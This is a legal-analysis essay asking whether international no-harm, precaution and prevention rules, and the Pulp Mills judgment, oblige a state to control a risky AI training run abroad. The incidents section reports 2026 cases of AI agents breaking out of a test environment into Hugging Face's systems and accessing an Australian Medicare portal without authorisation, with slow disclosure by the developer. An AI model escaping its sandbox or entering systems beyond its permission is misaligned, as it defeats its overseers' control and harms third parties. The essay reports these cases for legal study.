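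In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the International Court has allowed for a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has confined due diligence to a standard within particular rules. This is the most important question for State B. If the Commission eventually finds a general obligation, State B will no longer need to compare dangerous AI training to smoke crossing a border.

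In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow members of the Commission that most of their material comes from environmental and climate law, and that they should work out which elements can apply to other fields without distortion. The International Law Association, a scholarly body, gave up its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method for comparing fields.

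Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation. The prevention principle would be its environmental version, which applies only to significant harm and requires an impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. State B would gain a duty that clearly applies outside environmental law, but it might lose detailed procedures such as impact assessment, which would belong to the environmental version. A general duty to take care would protect State B much less if State A could decide for itself what care involves.

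Oyarzábal also reports that several states in the climate proceedings argued for a broader duty of diligence, one that covers more than environmental harm and applies even below the "significant" threshold. They made this argument to press large emitters over the climate, but if they later host AI laboratories, State B could cite it against them.

On 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission took on another topic, the identification and legal consequences of duties owed to all states. This work may help show whether the climate opinion's holding on such duties can apply to other global dangers. Commission projects usually take years, so neither project will produce an answer within a five-month training run.

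### A duty to regulate based on precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle and rely on neither *Trail Smelter* nor *Corfu Channel* as their main authority. The principle's best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

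Waiting for proof is sensible when a mistake can be corrected, they argue, but an AI system that escapes control could do irreversible damage. Precaution has already spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so they regard it as a general principle of international law that applies to dangerous technologies. They conclude that this principle, together with the duty to protect life under human rights law, obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists cannot say how large that risk is.

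The argument appeals to State B because it starts from scientific disagreement, so State A cannot simply reply that the laboratory's 1% figure is speculative. But several of its steps are weak, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority in their own footnotes.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is doubtful even in environmental law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law.

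Extending the precautionary principle to AI is harder still. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that, outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote that its reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". The law may have changed since then. The treaties on chemicals and biotechnology show that states will accept precaution elsewhere, but in each treaty they wrote it down for a particular danger.

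Permission to act is also different from a duty to act. Under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member "may" adopt provisional measures when the science is incomplete. The Rio wording helps State B by removing an excuse for delay, but State A could still dispute what it has to do. The term "cost-effective" gives State A another argument, because by banning the run it would lose whatever medicines or economic growth the model might have brought. Druzin and colleagues quote the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that the principle threatens to be "paralyzing", since both regulating and not regulating carry risks.

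The right to life raises a different problem, which is whose lives State A must protect. Under the main UN treaty on this right, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes its duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Most people in State B are neither in State A nor under its authority. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took a broader view in 2018. It said states must take appropriate measures to address activities in their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. Costa Rica also favours a broad reading, under which a state's jurisdiction extends to all rights whose enjoyment it effectively controls, at any distance.

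Other authorities take a narrower view of when human rights duties apply abroad. The United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over their emissions, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. Even under the Human Rights Committee's test, State A would argue that a 1% chance of harm through a chain of unpredictable machine behaviour is neither direct nor reasonably foreseeable. State B could reply that the laboratory's own written records show it did foresee the harm.

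The problem of distance largely disappears for human extinction, the risk Druzin and colleagues write about. An event that kills everyone would kill State A's own residents, whose lives it clearly must protect. State B, as another party to the same treaty, could then object that State A is neglecting its own people. This argument is weaker for the hypothetical training run, where the tests predict deaths abroad and may not point to anything so extreme.

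State B would probably do best to invoke precaution as part of the no-harm principle, to determine how much care State A must take. The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution takes this approach by including precautionary measures in due diligence if an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm. State B would then need to win only one contested point, that the no-harm duty covers AI, without also having to prove that precaution is a free-standing rule of general law.

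### Has any state made this claim about AI?

No government appears to have accused another of breaching the no-harm principle by allowing an AI training run. The closest statements are more general. Costa Rica's position covers computer networks and does not single out AI training. Oliver Dowden and António Guterres warned of extinction and an existential threat, but they were calling for future rules and did not say that a particular state was already breaking the law.

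The national and regional laws that Druzin and colleagues review don't fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to shut down certain systems safely, but it doesn't deal directly with extinction. Neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from advanced models. Even a stricter law would be limited evidence of customary international law, because a legislature can regulate AI for domestic reasons without believing it has a duty to other countries.

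The countries most likely to host a dangerous training run may have little interest in being the first to say whether the duty covers AI. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, observes that technologically powerful states in particular have tended to "wait and see" when asked how international law applies to computer networks. If a state with large AI laboratories recognised a duty, it might reasonably expect other states to invoke that duty against it.

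Their silence does not mean they have rejected the duty, since governments seldom take a position on a claim nobody has made. State B's objection in week three would be among the first pieces of state practice on the question, but it would add little if State B wrote only that it was worried. If State B asserted that State A had a legal duty to prevent the harm, State A would have to decide whether to deny this, and later courts could cite the objection and any reply.

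## Is AI training an ultrahazardous activity under the 2001 prevention articles?

Even if State B persuades a court that the duty not to harm other states covers AI, it will want to rely on the prevention articles, because they set out what a host state must do before any harm occurs. Article 1 limits them to activities that meet four conditions. The activity must not be prohibited by international law. It must take place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. It must carry a risk of significant harm to other states, and the harm must result from the activity's physical consequences.

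The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describes an ultrahazardous activity as one whose danger "is rarely expected to materialize" but would be grave if it did, meaning worse than significant, serious or substantial. A training run with a 1% chance of causing mass deaths seems to fit this description. But the label changes little by itself, because the articles already cover all hazardous activities. The main effect of a graver danger is that the host state must take more care.

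The Commission considered adding a list of dangerous activities and decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date. It thought the risk depends mostly on how and where someone carries out the activity, except in a few fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight. State B therefore doesn't have to explain why AI is missing from a list. But a training run to improve a translation app plainly isn't ultrahazardous, so State B has to make its case about this particular run, not about AI training in general.

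### A lawful activity with a host state

No treaty or customary rule forbids training an AI model, so State A's run meets the first condition. A run meant to design biological weapons would be different, because treaties ban those weapons. The Commission limited the articles to lawful activities so that a threatened state could demand precautions without first proving that the activity is illegal. If State A neglects the precautions, it may be responsible for that failure, but the run itself does not become prohibited.

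State B also loses nothing by starting with this claim, because it can argue later that the run was prohibited. A June 2001 draft of the commentary (International Law Commission, 2001) went further and would have let a state demand prevention "irrespective of whether the activity is or is not prohibited". The final commentary omits those words, so State B should still plead its two claims as alternatives.

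The second condition is easy to meet when the data centre is in State A, because territory is conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The articles also apply to activities still being planned, so State A's duties begin before the data centre starts operating. The definition of transboundary harm does not require State A and State B to share a border.

Other AI projects could be harder to assign to one state. A laboratory might have its headquarters in State C, rent computers in State A and split one training run between data centres in two countries. Where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply with the articles, and they must do so jointly when appropriate. If their claims to jurisdiction conflict, the territorial state's prevails. The Commission used "control" narrowly, to mean a state's actual rule over a place where it has no legal authority, such as South Africa's rule over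 Namibia after its right to govern there had ended. A country that only sells chips to State A doesn't have this kind of control.

### How likely, and how bad?

Article 2 defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission considers the latter typical of ultrahazardous activities. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must be a real and measurable detriment to something like health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment in another state.

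The threshold depends on the "combined effect" of an accident's probability and its magnitude. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, as in these invented cases:

| Invented activity | Chance of an accident | Deaths abroad if it happens | Expected deaths abroad | Probably covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant that often leaks | 50% | 4 | 2 | Yes: high probability, significant harm |
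| State A's training run | 1% | 200,000 | 2,000 | Yes: low probability, disastrous harm |
| A much safer training run | 0.001% | 200,000 | 2 | Probably, for the same reason |
| Minor software update | 0.001% | 4 | 0.00004 | No: very low probability, harm not disastrous |

The leaking plant and the safer training run have the same expected number of deaths, and the articles could require a state to take precautions against either. The articles don't cover the software update because the Commission did not want to impose duties on virtually every activity.

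Multiplying probability by deaths is only a rough guide, since the Commission gave no formula. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, four times the chemical plant's figure. If that were enough, a threatened state could object to almost any AI project by imagining a bad enough outcome. State A would be right to say that this defeats the purpose of a threshold, and that nobody can measure so small a chance. But a 1% chance is far larger, and State B did not make up that figure.

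The answer can also depend on what counts as the activity. If the laboratory plans 20 such runs, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. State B would want a court to assess the whole programme, while State A would want it to assess each run separately. This hardly matters in the invented case, because the single run already carries the kind of risk that the articles cover, a low probability of disaster.

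### What should a properly informed observer have known?

Risk is judged objectively, by what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known. An activity can therefore involve a risk even if the people in charge underestimated the danger or were unaware of it. If it causes harm that no informed observer could have foreseen, it involved no risk in the legal sense, however bad the result.

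State B has little need of this test, because the laboratory itself has measured the danger. The test would matter if the laboratory had taken no measurements, or had taken some and found nothing, because State B would then have to rely on what people in the field knew.

The articles can also cover an activity that becomes risky after it starts. The Commission's examples are a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake and a structure in which new science reveals a weakness. A training run that looked harmless at the start could therefore come under the articles later because of an event or discovery at another laboratory.

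Several incidents of this kind came to light in 2026. In July, agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the live systems of the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The loss was fairly benign because the agents had obtained only the answers to a test of hacking skill.

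OpenAI then reviewed its records and found an earlier incident in Australia. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which bases its timeline on documents released in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tips from the public. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence the agent had seen patient records.

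Some experts doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that a review of the portal's archived code suggested the agent might not have needed a workaround. The documents released later weaken that doubt, because OpenAI described a security vulnerability in an email and the agency's staff confirmed that one existed.

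Both incidents happened during testing. OpenAI said the Medicare access happened during "an internal evaluation", and the Hugging Face agents were in a test environment when they broke out. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that the company also said its models had interacted with several other Australian government services during training and evaluation, so some of those contacts may have happened in training. State A might object that testing a model is a different activity from training it. That objection seems weak when a laboratory is testing a model it is still developing, and State B could in any case complain about the tests too.

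An observer who knew about these events would have reason to expect that agents under development can enter foreign computer systems without anyone intending it, and that their developer may not notice for weeks. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. The *Policy Advisory* of the Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework also warns agencies that the most advanced AI increases the risk from known weaknesses in their systems. But reading health statistics is far less harmful than killing thousands of people, and State A could fairly say that the incidents make only the smaller harm foreseeable.

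### What did Australia say about the law?

Australia's reaction is the closest real example so far of how State B might respond, and the government discussed domestic law. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Marles, his deputy, said a taskforce would examine the "legal situation" where an agent gains unauthorised access "in an unintended way", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). In their reported statements, neither man accused the United States of failing to prevent harm to Australia.

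No domestic charges followed either. The agent had broken no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer.

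The Australian government decided to change the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from engaging in harmful conduct. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the planned AI regulator would oversee security during development as well as after release. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". That is close to the objective test of risk, but Burke was applying it to companies.

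State B could cite all this to show that a government thinks the law can require reasonable prevention during AI development. But it is poor evidence of a rule between states, since Australia never claimed that one existed. The government may have thought the incident too small to justify a quarrel with an ally. Marles stressed that its impact was "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), and a minor impact would be hard to call significant harm under Article 2.

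### Warnings from developers and scientists

A company's warning about its own product is useful evidence because the company has little reason to exaggerate the danger to regulators. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a report urging Australia to regulate, gives two examples from August 2025. OpenAI said its GPT-5 model might meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Google said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some areas to reach an "early alert threshold" for such threats. The release also reports that 42% of the experts consulted thought misuse of dangerous AI capabilities could kill more than 1,000 Australians a year, or cost over $20 billion, unless the government regulated effectively.

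The release comes from campaigners, and newer models have since replaced both of these. The companies' warnings would still make it hard for a host state to say it had no reason to look into the danger. They give State B only limited help, however, because they are about people misusing a model, while State B fears that a model will cause harm without being asked to.

For that danger, a court would probably look for a scientific source independent of both states. The International AI Safety Report is the obvious candidate, because independent experts write it to inform governments and it makes no policy recommendations. Australia had a representative on the expert advisory panel for the report's *Second key update* (2025), and a government that takes part in this way can't easily plead ignorance of its findings. But the first edition, published in January 2025, described experts as divided,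 with some thinking loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely. State B could use the report to show that informed people take the risk seriously, though it would still have to rely on the laboratory's 1% figure for the probability.

### Would the harm be physical?

The fourth condition is the hardest for State B. The Commission included it to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. If State A's central bank raises interest rates and factories close in State B, the prevention articles do not apply. If that purpose were the only test, a deadly AI accident should be covered, because it is much more like a gas leak than a rise in interest rates.

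The commentary is stricter than this purpose required. The International Law Commission wrote that the activity must have a physical quality and that its consequences must flow from that quality. The link must arise from the very nature of the activity. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles don't cover the danger that State A will use its missiles against State B, because storing missiles does not mean that anyone will fire them. They do cover the danger that explosives in the same depot will go off by accident.

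The example contains two separate requirements. The harm must not depend on someone's later decision to use the weapons, and it must come from a physical property of the weapons, such as explosiveness.

State B has a strong argument on the first point. In a loss of control, nobody decides to hurt anyone, and the harmful behaviour comes from properties the model acquired in training. State A might answer that an agent selects its own actions, which makes it more like the soldier who fires a missile than the missile. That comparison is hard to accept in law because an AI system is not a legal person. Treating its behaviour as an independent decision would also let a host state escape its duty precisely because the system was out of control.

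The second requirement is a bigger problem. A training run is physical in that it uses a building full of chips, which consume a great deal of electricity and give off heat. If the building caught fire and toxic smoke crossed the border, the articles would plainly apply. But the deaths that State B fears would come from what software does on other people's computers, rather than from heat or smoke, and State A will say that software, unlike explosives, is information rather than matter.

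State B could reply that a model is also physical, since it exists as numbers stored on chips and affects the world through electrical signals that can open a valve or stop a pump. This is true, but bank transfers and propaganda broadcasts also work through electrical signals. If that were enough to meet the fourth condition, the condition would exclude almost nothing.

A better reply is that Article 1 requires "physical consequences", and a hospital without power or a town with poisoned water is a physical consequence in any ordinary sense of the words. The requirement that the activity itself have a physical quality appears only in the commentary. The Commission also accepted that a chain of causes can have several intermediate links, so it shouldn't matter that the harm passes through a few computer networks.

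State A's reading fits the commentary better, while State B's better fits the article and the Commission's stated reason for it. State B's reading seems better where an accident would kill people, since it would be strange for a rule meant to exclude economic policy to also exclude mass death. No court has had to choose between the two readings.

### Which of the feared harms are covered?

Even on State B's reading, several of the things that people fear from AI are outside the prevention articles.

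**Damage to infrastructure** is the strongest case for applying the articles. If a model that nobody was directing shut down a power grid or a water system abroad, the damage would be physical and no human decision would come between the training run and the harm. If a hacker or State A's intelligence service used the model to attack the same grid, the harm would result from a human decision, as it does when a soldier fires a missile. The articles could therefore cover one blackout but not another, depending on how each began, though other rules would apply to the deliberate attack.

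Escape and intrusion are less clear cases. Nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal, so the incident passes the first requirement. But the agent only read files and wrote a small test file, and the Hugging Face agents did roughly the same, obtaining test answers. A model that copied itself to servers in State B would also have caused no physical harm yet. State B would do better to present an escape as a step towards physical harm than as the harm itself.

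Porcaro meets a similar obstacle in American tort law. US courts classify blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste as ultrahazardous, and they generally make the operator pay for any harm, however careful it was. (The 2001 articles attach no such consequence to the word.) Porcaro wants the label to cover advanced AI, but he concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to a risk of injury or property damage, not to data theft or financial loss. State B's argument is strongest where a cyber risk leads to physical harm, which is also where Porcaro thinks courts are most likely to extend the label.

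Help with biological weapons probably falls outside the articles, even though disease is a physical harm, because someone must decide to make the weapon and release it. The attempt on American government systems that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 similarly required state-sponsored hackers to use its model, Claude. State B can reasonably reply that a missile belongs to one government, which may never use it, whereas a public model may have millions of users, a few of whom very likely have terrible intentions. At that scale, misuse starts to resemble a leak. But the Commission asked whether the danger is inherent in the thing stored, not how likely someone is to choose to use it. This harm would also usually follow from releasing the model, which is a separate activity from training it and requires different precautions.

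The articles don't cover economic disruption. If State A's new model put half of State B's accountants out of work, that would be the kind of socio-economic effect the Commission meant to exclude. State B would have a slightly stronger case if an accident froze its payment system, because the harm wouldn't result from a policy. But the direct effects would still be financial, so State B would have to show that people went without food or medicine as a result.

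The prevention articles most clearly exclude a rival's military dominance. If State A uses AI to build weapons that nobody can resist, the danger to State B comes from what State A may decide to do with them, as it does with a missile stockpile. The articles therefore do not cover the fear behind the claim that a bid for superintelligence is an act of war, however reasonable that fear may be.

State B might be able to rely on customary law for some of these harms, if Coco and Dias are right that the customary duty is wider than the articles and covers some non-physical harm. But that rule is more contested, and State B would have to show separately that it includes the detailed procedures in the articles.

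### Comparison with dimming the sun

Lawyers have already applied the duty of prevention to solar radiation modification, another technology with no treaty of its own. It would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by having aircraft spray particles into the upper atmosphere. It might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly stopped. Sulyok (2025) argues in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm limits such projects even before they harm anyone.

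Solar radiation modification would easily pass the physical-consequences test, since its effects flow directly from particles in the air. It also belongs nearer the high-probability end of Article 2's range, because some scientists expect it to cause damage abroad even if everything goes to plan, whereas an AI disaster would be an unlikely accident.

State B can learn from Sulyok's treatment of uncertainty about solar radiation modification. The UN's environment agency calls knowledge of the technology "extremely limited", yet scholars argue that some of its dangers are foreseeable, because the UN's climate science panel has described with high confidence the effects of stopping it suddenly. A state can apparently foresee one danger well enough to have to act on it while much else about the technology remains unknown. There is no scientific finding of that strength about loss of control of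 AI. But AI agents have already got into foreign systems, even if they did little damage there, whereas the harms from solar radiation modification exist only in projections.

Sulyok sets out three readings of the duty. On the strictest, states must give up a technology if they cannot rule out harm to others. On the middle reading, they may develop it with safeguards such as openness and a prior impact assessment. On the weakest, they may go ahead as long as they take steps to reduce and repair the side effects. She compares the strictest reading to the EU AI Act's outright bans on certain practices, and the middle one to the Council of Europe's AI convention. She rejects the weakest because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. She also thinks there are strong arguments that deploying solar radiation modification would be unlawful.

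The middle reading fits the prevention articles best, since they require precautions but give a threatened state no veto. Sulyok writes about customary law, which could be stricter, but part of her case for a stricter reading would be hard to apply to State A. She relies on the International Court's remark, in the Srebrenica massacre case, that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something it actively took part in. That would count against a government that sprayed the particles or trained the model itself, but State A has done neither.

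Governments have also been quicker to object to solar radiation modification than to AI. In February 2024, Switzerland proposed further research to the UN Environment Assembly, then withdrew the proposal after African states refused to consider the technology as an answer to climate change. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium later that year. African governments objected before anyone had deployed the technology, whereas Australia complained to a company about an AI incident only after it had happened.

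Sulyok leaves open whether states must take as much care over research as over deployment. A good argument for treating the two differently exists for solar radiation modification, because scientists can run computer models or release a small amount of material without changing the weather abroad, and the great danger comes with large-scale use. The argument is weaker for AI laboratories, because the agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's systems did so during testing, and the accident feared in State B's case would happen before the laboratory released anything.

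## What did the Pulp Mills judgment require of a state that licenses a risky plant?

If AI training counts as a hazardous activity, State B must next show what State A should have done about it. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had licensed private companies to build pulp mills that Argentina thought dangerous, and the court had to decide how much care Uruguay owed Argentina. State B is in roughly the same position as Argentina, except that Argentina could rely on a treaty with Uruguay.

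### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which created a joint river commission. Under the treaty, a state planning works that could affect the river has to follow a fixed procedure:

1. The state tells the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country.
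2. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot decide, the state notifies its neighbour and supplies enough technical data to judge the likely effects.
3. The neighbour has 180 days to respond.
4. If the neighbour objects, it gives technical reasons and suggests changes, and the two states have another 180 days to agree.
5. If they fail, either state may go to the International Court of Justice.

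ENCE, a Spanish company, planned a pulp mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos and gave Uruguay's environmental agency an impact assessment in July 2002. The river commission asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again in April 2003, but received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003. ENCE abandoned the site in 2006 without building the mill.

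Botnia, a Finnish company, planned another mill a few kilometres downstream. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as one of the largest in the world. Uruguay authorised the mill in February 2005 and by the end of August had also approved the site clearance, a port, a chimney and the foundations. The two foreign ministries set up a group that met 12 times between August 2005 and January 2006 to seek a settlement while construction continued. By 3 February 2006 both governments had declared the talks a failure, and Argentina went to court in May. The mill started operating in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

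Argentina asked the Court to find that Uruguay had broken the treaty by authorising the mills, and to order Uruguay to restore the earlier situation, which meant dismantling Botnia's mill. It also wanted compensation and guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. Uruguay asked the Court to reject all of this and to confirm its right to keep the mill running. The Court had already refused requests for provisional measures from Argentina in 2006 and Uruguay in 2007.

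The Court's jurisdiction came from the 1975 treaty, so it could decide only disputes about that treaty. It declined to consider Argentina's complaints about noise, bad smells and the look of the mill, and it could not rule on whether Uruguay had complied with other conventions on wildlife and pollution. The Court used customary law only to help interpret the treaty.

### When did Uruguay have to tell Argentina?

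The International Court of Justice held that a state must inform the river commission as soon as a plan is developed enough for a preliminary look, and in any event before granting the initial environmental authorisation. It rejected Uruguay's argument that the commission could not judge a plan until all the technical data were ready, which might be after the first permit. The state must also send its neighbour the full impact assessment before deciding whether the project is environmentally acceptable, so that the neighbour can help complete the assessment. Uruguay sent Argentina the assessment for the ENCE mill 18 days after authorising it, and began sending the file for the Botnia mill about six months after authorising that one.

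Uruguay also pointed out that the companies had briefed the commission themselves. The Court held that information from companies or other private sources cannot replace information from the state. State A might try a similar defence, because AI laboratories often publish safety reports. But if State A has a duty to notify State B, those reports would not fulfil it.

Uruguay also could not rely on its own legislation, which did not require it to send the assessments before issuing the permits. Its better argument was that an understanding the two foreign ministers reached in March 2004 had replaced the treaty procedure for both mills. The Court accepted that the two states could agree on a different procedure for a particular project. But Uruguay never sent the commission the information about the ENCE mill that it had promised in the understanding, and the understanding did not cover the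 Botnia mill.

### Could Uruguay build while Argentina objected?

Uruguay could not build the mills or authorise anyone else to build them during the consultation and negotiation periods. The Court reasoned that talks would be pointless if one side could go ahead before they ended. Uruguay said it had allowed only preliminary work, such as foundations, but the Court treated that work as part of construction. Uruguay therefore broke its duty to negotiate by authorising construction before the talks had failed.

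The Court held that after negotiations with Argentina failed, Uruguay could "proceed with construction at its own risk" from 3 February 2006. Argentina had argued that Uruguay still had to wait for the Court's judgment. Uruguay answered that this would give Argentina a veto, and cited the International Law Commission's prevention articles, under which a host state may still authorise an activity after consultations fail if it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The Court found that the treaty did not ban construction after the negotiation period, and did not make the Court responsible for deciding whether to authorise a mill.

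On this reasoning, State B could ask State A to suspend the training run while they talk, but not to keep it suspended until a court has ruled. Even a suspension during talks could be valuable, since the periods in the river treaty add up to 390 days, more than twice the length of the five-month run. But those periods bind only Argentina and Uruguay, and State A could argue that a few weeks of talks are enough for software.

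State B's lawyers should question whether the words "at its own risk" suit AI. Uruguay risked having to tear down an expensive mill if it lost, and the Court had said in 2006 that building the mill would not create a fait accompli. But no court can order a state to undo mass deaths, and if State A goes ahead, people in State B bear much of the risk that the laboratory will lose control of its model. This is a good argument for a stricter rule, but the Court did not have to consider it in a dispute about wastewater.

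### Supervising a private company

The International Court of Justice held that the treaty obliged Uruguay to exercise due diligence. Argentina had claimed that harmful pollution would by itself be a breach. Due diligence requires suitable rules and measures, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state is responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules on a company under its jurisdiction.

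This holding comes closest to State B's complaint about State A. State A could not defend itself merely by pointing to a well-drafted AI law if its regulator never checked whether the laboratory obeyed it.

Uruguay had a decree on water quality and a permit with conditions for the mill, and its environmental agency monitored the river separately from the mill's operator, Botnia. Consultants for the International Finance Corporation, which helped finance the mill, also checked its performance. On 9 January 2008, a measure of chlorinated pollutants in the wastewater reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6. The permit allowed readings to be averaged over a year, and the Court would not find a breach without convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

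Due diligence also required careful consideration of the plant's technology. Botnia used a pulping process that already accounted for about 80% of world production in 2001. Both countries accepted a European Commission document as the industry standard, and the Court found no evidence that the mill's discharges failed to meet the standard of the best available techniques.

State A would find it harder to produce an agreed standard like this for preventing loss of control. The Court's tolerance of one bad reading would also be little help. Yearly averages suit a pollutant that a mill discharges every day, but a model might do all its damage in one escape.

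### Impact assessment as a customary duty

For countries without a river treaty, the most important holding is that a state must assess the environmental impact of a proposed industrial activity that may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The Court found that states had adopted this practice so widely that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". A state that plans such an activity without an assessment has not exercised due diligence. Payne, writing two days after the judgment, put this holding in her title, and the Court reaffirmed the duty in its 2025 climate opinion.

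The Court's reasoning in 2010 was thin, since the Court gave no examples of the state practice that had created the duty to carry out an assessment. It also did not need to persuade Uruguay, which agreed that the Botnia mill required one.

The two governments disagreed about what the assessment should contain. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on assessing harm across borders that neither country had joined, and on non-binding guidelines from the UN Environment Programme. The Court held that neither the river treaty nor general international law specifies the contents. Each state decides what the assessment must cover, in its legislation or when it authorises the project, but it must consider the project's nature and size, its likely harm and the need for due diligence. It must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead, and monitor the effects throughout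 the project's life where necessary.

Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other sites for the mill. The record showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations before choosing Fray Bentos, and had rejected one partly because it was an important bird habitat. The UN guidelines call for a description of practical alternatives "as appropriate". The International Court of Justice's press release from the day of the judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), leaves out those two words, which makes the requirement look firmer than it is. Anyone arguing that State A had to study safer ways of training the model should quote the judgment instead.

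Argentina also argued that Uruguay had to consult the people the mill might affect. The Court found no such duty in the texts Argentina relied on, and in any case Uruguay had consulted people from both sides of the river. Participants at one public hearing submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns.

State A's freedom to choose what the assessment covers seriously weakens State B's case. State A could accept a short report from the laboratory, written to its own template, and say that it had done its duty. State B would have to reply that an assessment that ignores the main danger is not diligent. Uruguay had argued that a state need not assess "remote or purely speculative risks". The Court neither adopted nor rejected that phrase, and State A would surely try to apply it to a 1% chance, even if its own laboratory had made the estimate.

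### Who had to prove what?

Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. Alternatively, it argued that the two countries should bear the burden of proof equally. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that a party that asserts a fact must prove it, and that precaution may be relevant to interpreting the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof.

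Argentina had plenty of evidence of problems in the river, including an algal bloom in February 2009, malformed microscopic animals, clams that had lost fat, and dioxin in a species of fish. But it could not show a clear link between the animals' problems and the mill. The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the discharges had harmed the river.

The Court added that a respondent should help by providing evidence in its possession. This was of little help to Argentina, which had gathered a lot of data from monitoring sites on its own bank of the river and had access to Uruguay's data. It could help State B more, because State B cannot sample a training run from across the border and almost everything it needs to know is on the laboratory's computers.

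### A breach, and a mill that kept running

By 13 votes to one, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate, and that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. Only the judge Uruguay had appointed for the case dissented. By 11 votes to three, the Court found no breach of the substantive duties to protect the river. Argentina's appointed judge dissented, as did Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who thought the Court should have used its own experts to weigh the science. The Court unanimously rejected the two countries' other requests.

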